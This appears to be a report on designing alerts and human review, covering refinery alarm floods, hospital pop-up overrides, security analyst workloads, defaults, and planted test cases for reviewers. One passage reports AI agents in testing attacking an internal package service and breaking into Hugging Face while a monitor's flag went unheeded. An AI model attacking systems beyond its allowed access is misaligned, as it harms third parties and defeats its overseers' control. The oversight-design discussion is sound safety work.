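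A control room that receives one alarm every ten minutes gets about 52,600 a year, so another 275 would raise its yearly average by only 0.5%. Because an average would hide such a burst, the standards also limit the number of alarms in any ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms until something goes wrong. Most alarm systems fail at that point, because one fault disturbs many measurements and each sets off its own alarm.

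Fewer alarms might not have been enough. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several other failures. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and no display gave the operators an overview of the process. The company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Even with only one alarm, an operator misled by the valve reading could have looked for the fault in the wrong place. A rule that required a shutdown after, say, an hour of unexplained alarms would not have required the operator to find the fault.

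Four years later, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, according to *Alarm handling*, a briefing from the oil and gas industry group HPOG. They received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or between two and three every ten minutes, and 8,500 during one incident.

### Finding the alerts that cause most of the work

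On older control panels, each alarm needed its own light and wiring, so adding one often meant giving up another. Software removed that limit, and engineers began setting alarms on almost everything. Hospitals have had a similar experience with pop-up alerts.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, from January to June 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. A panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff then considered why staff overrode the worst ones.

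| Alert | Times shown | Overridden | What the panel found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's home medications not verified | 303,166 | 99% | It fires if a doctor starts the check before the pharmacist has finished |
| Possible suicidal thoughts | 141,431 | 98% | It reacts to a diagnosis such as depression in the patient's history, rather than the reason for admission |
| Blood transfusion record incomplete | 117,186 | 96% | It asks for details that staff cannot complete at that point |
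| Nutrition screening | 99,339 | 86% | A regulation requires it |

The panel's explanations point to different remedies for the four alerts, although the override rates alone would suggest retiring them all. The first alert needs to wait for the pharmacist. The second concerns a danger that no hospital would want to ignore, so it needs a better trigger. Rules and compliance requirements accounted for four of the eight alerts with persistently high override counts. A hospital can't just switch those off, but it may be able to move them out of a pop-up.

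Alerts need repeated review because a working alert can start to malfunction when the hospital changes. Overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The hospital had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the alert no longer fitted the way people worked. It originally served infection-control administrators, but someone had later modified it to interrupt nurses and doctors.

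Staff complaints can help identify bad alerts but are a poor basis for deciding which to remove. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that surveyed its doctors about 35 types of alert and then removed two of the three they disliked most. One only told the doctor that a drug was powerful, and the other warned that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription with many drugs. The most unpopular alert, which told doctors that pharmacists would not check prescriptions after a certain time, apparently stayed. Keeping it was defensible, because a doctor who knows that nobody will check a prescription has a reason to reread it.

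A team should test a change to its alerts before making it. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes Vanderbilt University Medical Center's Clickbusters programme, which reviews each alert in ten steps, including checking the clinical evidence, consulting the people affected and trying the new version in a test system. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests rerunning the past month's or year's alarms with the proposed changes in place. A security team could do the same with its logs to see which confirmed attacks the new settings would have missed.

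### What fewer, better alerts achieved

The largest measured reduction in alerts comes from remote monitoring. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, the raw measurements produced a median of 74 alerts per patient per day. Removing faulty sensor readings reduced this only to 67, but requiring deviations to be severe and long enough reduced it to 5. A nurse with ten such patients would go from about 740 alerts a day to about 50. This filter delays alerts because a deviation must last before it triggers one, and the alert counts don't measure whether any patient came to harm in the meantime.

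A pop-up can also be worth the interruption. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* tested one for doctors treating bacterial sinusitis. At first, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not show it. Doctors prescribed the best antibiotic treatment for 7% of patients in that period and for 30% once they could see the alert. The study was not randomised, so something else could have changed between the periods. But the share of patients who received supportive care, which the alert was not meant to affect, stayed about the same, at 66% before doctors could see the alert and 71% after.

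Doctors took a median of seven seconds to deal with this alert, which appeared while they were choosing a treatment and could act on it at once. An interruption makes sense under those conditions, or when a delay would let harm occur. Other alerts can wait in a list. The main problem with pop-ups is usually that people get used to dismissing them unread, rather than the time they take. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours, or under five seconds each.

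### Setting the volume from the staff available

Teams could choose a threshold based on the hours that reviewers have, but they usually choose it first and then try to cope with the alerts. The screen on the example network passes 217 alerts a day to the eight analysts. At ten minutes each, these take about 36 of the team's 48 hours. If the team also carries out 14 audits a day to check the screen and its own reviewers, the audits take another 2.3 hours and bring the total to about 80% of the analysts' time.

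A manager might see the other 20% as waste, but alerts don't arrive at even intervals. With two analysts always on duty, alerts arriving at random and reviews varying widely around ten minutes, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before someone opens an alert:

average wait = 10 minutes × u² / (1 − u²)

where u is the share of the analysts' time in use. At 80% the wait is about 18 minutes. At 90% it is 43 minutes, and at 95% it is an hour and a half. Real waits would be longer, since alerts often come in bursts. The spare time also covers absences. If one of the eight analysts is ill, the same work takes up 92% of the remaining hours, and if two are ill the team can't finish even the 217 alerts.

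Using 80% of the 48 hours leaves time for about 230 reviews, or 216 after the audits, so the team should set its screen to pass on roughly 216 alerts. Staffing therefore determines how many attacks the screen hides, and someone has to ask whether more staff would be worthwhile. The screen suppresses about 801 alerts a day, of which an average of 0.9 are real attacks. If a missed attack costs $10,000, an extra analyst who read suppressed alerts at random would prevent about $11 of losses per alert, barely more than the $10 each review costs. The case for hiring would be stronger if the screen hid three attacks a day, or if one attack could ruin the company.

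### An owner, a deadline and a default

Staff can have enough time and good evidence and still do nothing if no particular person has to act. Xie and colleagues reviewed digital systems in hospitals and found that nurses' digital skills helped them adapt but could not make up for too few staff or unclear accountability. An alert should therefore have one named owner. Others may see it, as long as they know who is handling it. The owner may be asleep, busy or travelling, so the alert also needs a deadline, after which it passes to a named deputy.

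The system also needs a *default*, meaning what happens if nobody responds to an alert. For most alerts today, the activity continues. OpenAI used that default before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June 2026 while they were attacking an internal service that supplies software packages, but the run continued. OpenAI took the service offline only when it failed on 4 July, and by then the agents had a permanent account on it.

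OpenAI has since reversed the default, so unresolved issues will automatically pause the work. Staff will also receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem. The 30-minute limit covers only the delivery of the alert, so the rule also needs a limit on how long an issue may stay unresolved. A pause alone would not necessarily have prevented the breach, because people still have to use that time to find the cause. OpenAI stopped its tests on 4 July and revoked the agents' credentials, but it resumed testing on 7 July and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

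An engineer whose experiment will automatically pause in ten minutes may be tempted to mark the alert as resolved to keep it running. Closing an alert should therefore require a reason that someone else can check. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person overseeing an AI system should not be someone who benefits when its output is approved. Similarly, if the person who halts a refinery unit has to answer for the lost production, while nobody has to answer for running it another hour, the unit will tend to keep running. A written rule for when to stop and a promise not to punish honest mistakes would make it easier to halt the unit, but would also lead to some unnecessary stoppages.

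Finally, a decision has to reach everyone who saw the alert. The cancellation at Kenwood High School was a separate message, and the principal overlooked it. If the alert is a link to one shared record, its status can change on every screen at once. According to HPOG, an operator needs to know from the alarm system when the situation has returned to normal. Control rooms also let an operator *shelve* a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. A security team could likewise give each suppression rule an expiry date, so that a rule written for last year's scanner doesn't keep hiding attacks from that scanner's address.

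### One alert, specified

Suppose that an employee's account signs in from a new country on an unregistered device and begins to download customer records. A complete design for this alert might look like this:

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Shown first | The device and address, any business trip in the employee's calendar, and the size of the download compared with the past month |
| Shown after the analyst has recorded a first view | The severity label and the model's summary |
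| Owner | One of the two analysts on duty, by name; the shift leader after 10 minutes |
| Deadline | 15 minutes from the alert |
| Default | End the session and block downloads, but leave the employee's phone and email working |
| Power to stop | The analyst may suspend the account without asking anyone |
| Closing | The analyst gives a reason and the evidence; the alert changes to "closed" on every screen, and any block ends |

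The analyst sees the evidence before the verdict because people who had to think first in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues followed wrong advice less often. They also rejected more correct advice. The 15-minute deadline is shorter than the average wait of 18 minutes, so this alert has to interrupt the analyst's other work. If 5% of the 217 alerts had this priority, as the plant standards advise, the analysts would be interrupted about 11 times a day.

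A sensible default depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that wrongly blocking an employee's downloads for an hour costs $100 and a missed theft costs $10,000. By the rule for setting thresholds, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of theft exceeds 100 / 10,100, or about 1%. The average alert in the screened queue has a 7.9% chance of being real, so the block is easily justified. If the default were to disconnect a production system, and doing so wrongly cost $200,000, the chance would have to exceed 95%, and waking a second person would be the better default.

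Attackers could exploit even a default that normally does little harm. To disrupt the company, they could imitate the pattern on many accounts and get the owners locked out. The team would need to limit how many accounts the system can block by itself in an hour and require a person to decide on any further blocks.

### Planting cases with known answers

A design alone doesn't show whether reviewers notice real cases. Airport security regularly tests this by adding fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images. The software records which weapons are fake, so it can log each miss and notify the screener immediately.

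Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for people who oversee AI agents, but they report no trial of it. They call the planted errors *canaries*, and suggest that an organisation could give a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was in effect a large test of this kind, and it showed a weakness that was not visible in the 93% approval rate from ordinary use.

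Planted cases are far more efficient than random audits at measuring misses. The team on the example network would have to check about 2,400 suppressed alerts to rule out more than one hidden attack a day. If it plants attacks instead, it knows how many there are to find. Suppose 2 of its 14 daily audits are simulated attacks in the ordinary queue, and analysts catch 42 of the 60 planted over 30 days. Their estimated sensitivity is about 70%, with a plausible range of roughly 58% to 80%. This takes 20 minutes of work a day. The sample is too small to judge individuals, since each of the eight analysts would have seen only seven or eight planted attacks.

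What a planted attack tests depends on where the team puts it. An attack added to the queue tests only the analyst, while one written into the raw logs also tests the detector and the screen. If analysts catch 70% of the attacks planted in their queue but only 50% of those planted in the logs, the software is losing some before anyone sees them.

Planted cases can only test for attacks that someone has thought of, and staff may learn to recognise the fakes. The tests may also sharpen their attention, as happened with the students in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, so staff could perform better than they did before testing began. The team must also stop a planted alert from triggering the default on a real employee's account, and keep the fakes out of the data that retrains the detector.

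The other 12 audits can therefore go to suppressed alerts. Perhaps eight should come from alerts that the screen narrowly rejected, where real attacks are more likely, and four from those it rejected with high confidence. Twelve audits a day are too few to estimate the miss rate reliably, but they may reveal a kind of attack that nobody thought to plant. Random checks work much better where misses are common. On the ward of 200 patients, 4 of the 166 patients the detector did not flag were misses, so a doctor who reviewed those 166 charts could find them all.

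### Agreement rates and review times

Many organisations measure oversight by how often reviewers agree with the machine. Suppose a machine makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 90 are correct. Three reviewers handle them differently:

| Reviewer | Agrees with the machine | Wrong recommendations caught | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the ten wrong ones | 90% | 10 of 10 | 100 |
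| Rejects ten at random | 90% | About 1 of 10 | About 82 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 of 10 | 90 |

The first two reviewers have the same agreement rate, but the first is perfect and the second is worse than having no reviewer. A manager who demanded more disagreement to prove that oversight was real might get the second kind, while one who rewarded agreement would get the third.

The useful figures are how often the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations and how often they accept correct ones. Calculating them requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, so the team could plant wrong ones too. For example, it could show an analyst a summary stating that a scan came from the organisation's own scanner, when the address in the alert belongs to another machine. Checking the device database would reveal the error, but an analyst who trusts the summary will close the alert.

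Review times are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who take no longer over complicated actions than simple ones. Another warning sign is a reviewer who stops asking for more information when more is at stake. These signs justify a closer look but don't prove carelessness. Doctors spent only seven seconds on the sinusitis alert, yet it seems to have improved prescribing. But an analyst who closes a network alert in three seconds cannot have looked up the address.

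Recording review times is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and staff may adapt to it. If managers treat fast reviews as suspect, an analyst can leave an alert open for longer without examining it. Planted cases are harder to game because the analyst has to find the problem. Either measure would probably give more reliable results if the organisation used it to adjust workloads rather than to discipline people.

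### When a person should not review the alert

Human review is the wrong safeguard when there isn't enough time for it. If a tank would overflow two minutes after the alarm and the operator needs ten to respond, the plant needs a valve that closes by itself. If an AI agent can delete a database in a second, only an automatic block on the command can prevent the deletion.

Automatic action is also reasonable when a mistake is easy to reverse and the machine is at least as accurate as the people who would check it. The first condition allows blocking a download for an hour but not sending armed police to a school. To check the second, the organisation needs to test its own reviewers working at their usual pace. People would still be responsible for examining the system's errors, hearing complaints from those it affected, and switching it off if it got worse.

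Sometimes the best choice is to have no detector. Let p be the precision of an alert, e the chance that a response to a true alert prevents the loss, and L the size of the loss. Reviewing the alert is worthwhile only if

p × e × L > cost of the review + expected harm from acting on a wrong alert

On the example network before screening, p is 1.8% and L is $10,000. If every response to a real attack prevented the loss, each alert would be worth about $177 and cost $10 to review. If only one response in twenty did, each alert would be worth less than $9, and the team would save money by switching the detector off, even before counting any harm from false alerts. The kidney alerts that Wilson and colleagues tested had a precision of almost 100%, but clinicians had no response that improved patients' outcomes, so e was close to zero and greater accuracy could not have helped.

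Withdrawing a detector can be tested like any other change. Some hospitals use mobilisation alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up, leaving a nurse only seconds to reach the bed. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* reports a randomised trial in which wards reduced their use of these alarms or stopped using them. On wards that had used them heavily, reducing their use did not increase falls by more than a margin set in advance. The trial could not establish whether removing them altogether was equally safe. Patients on wards without the alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less, but they did not rate their sleep as better overall. A hospital that uses many of these alarms therefore has good reason to use fewer, but not yet to remove them all.
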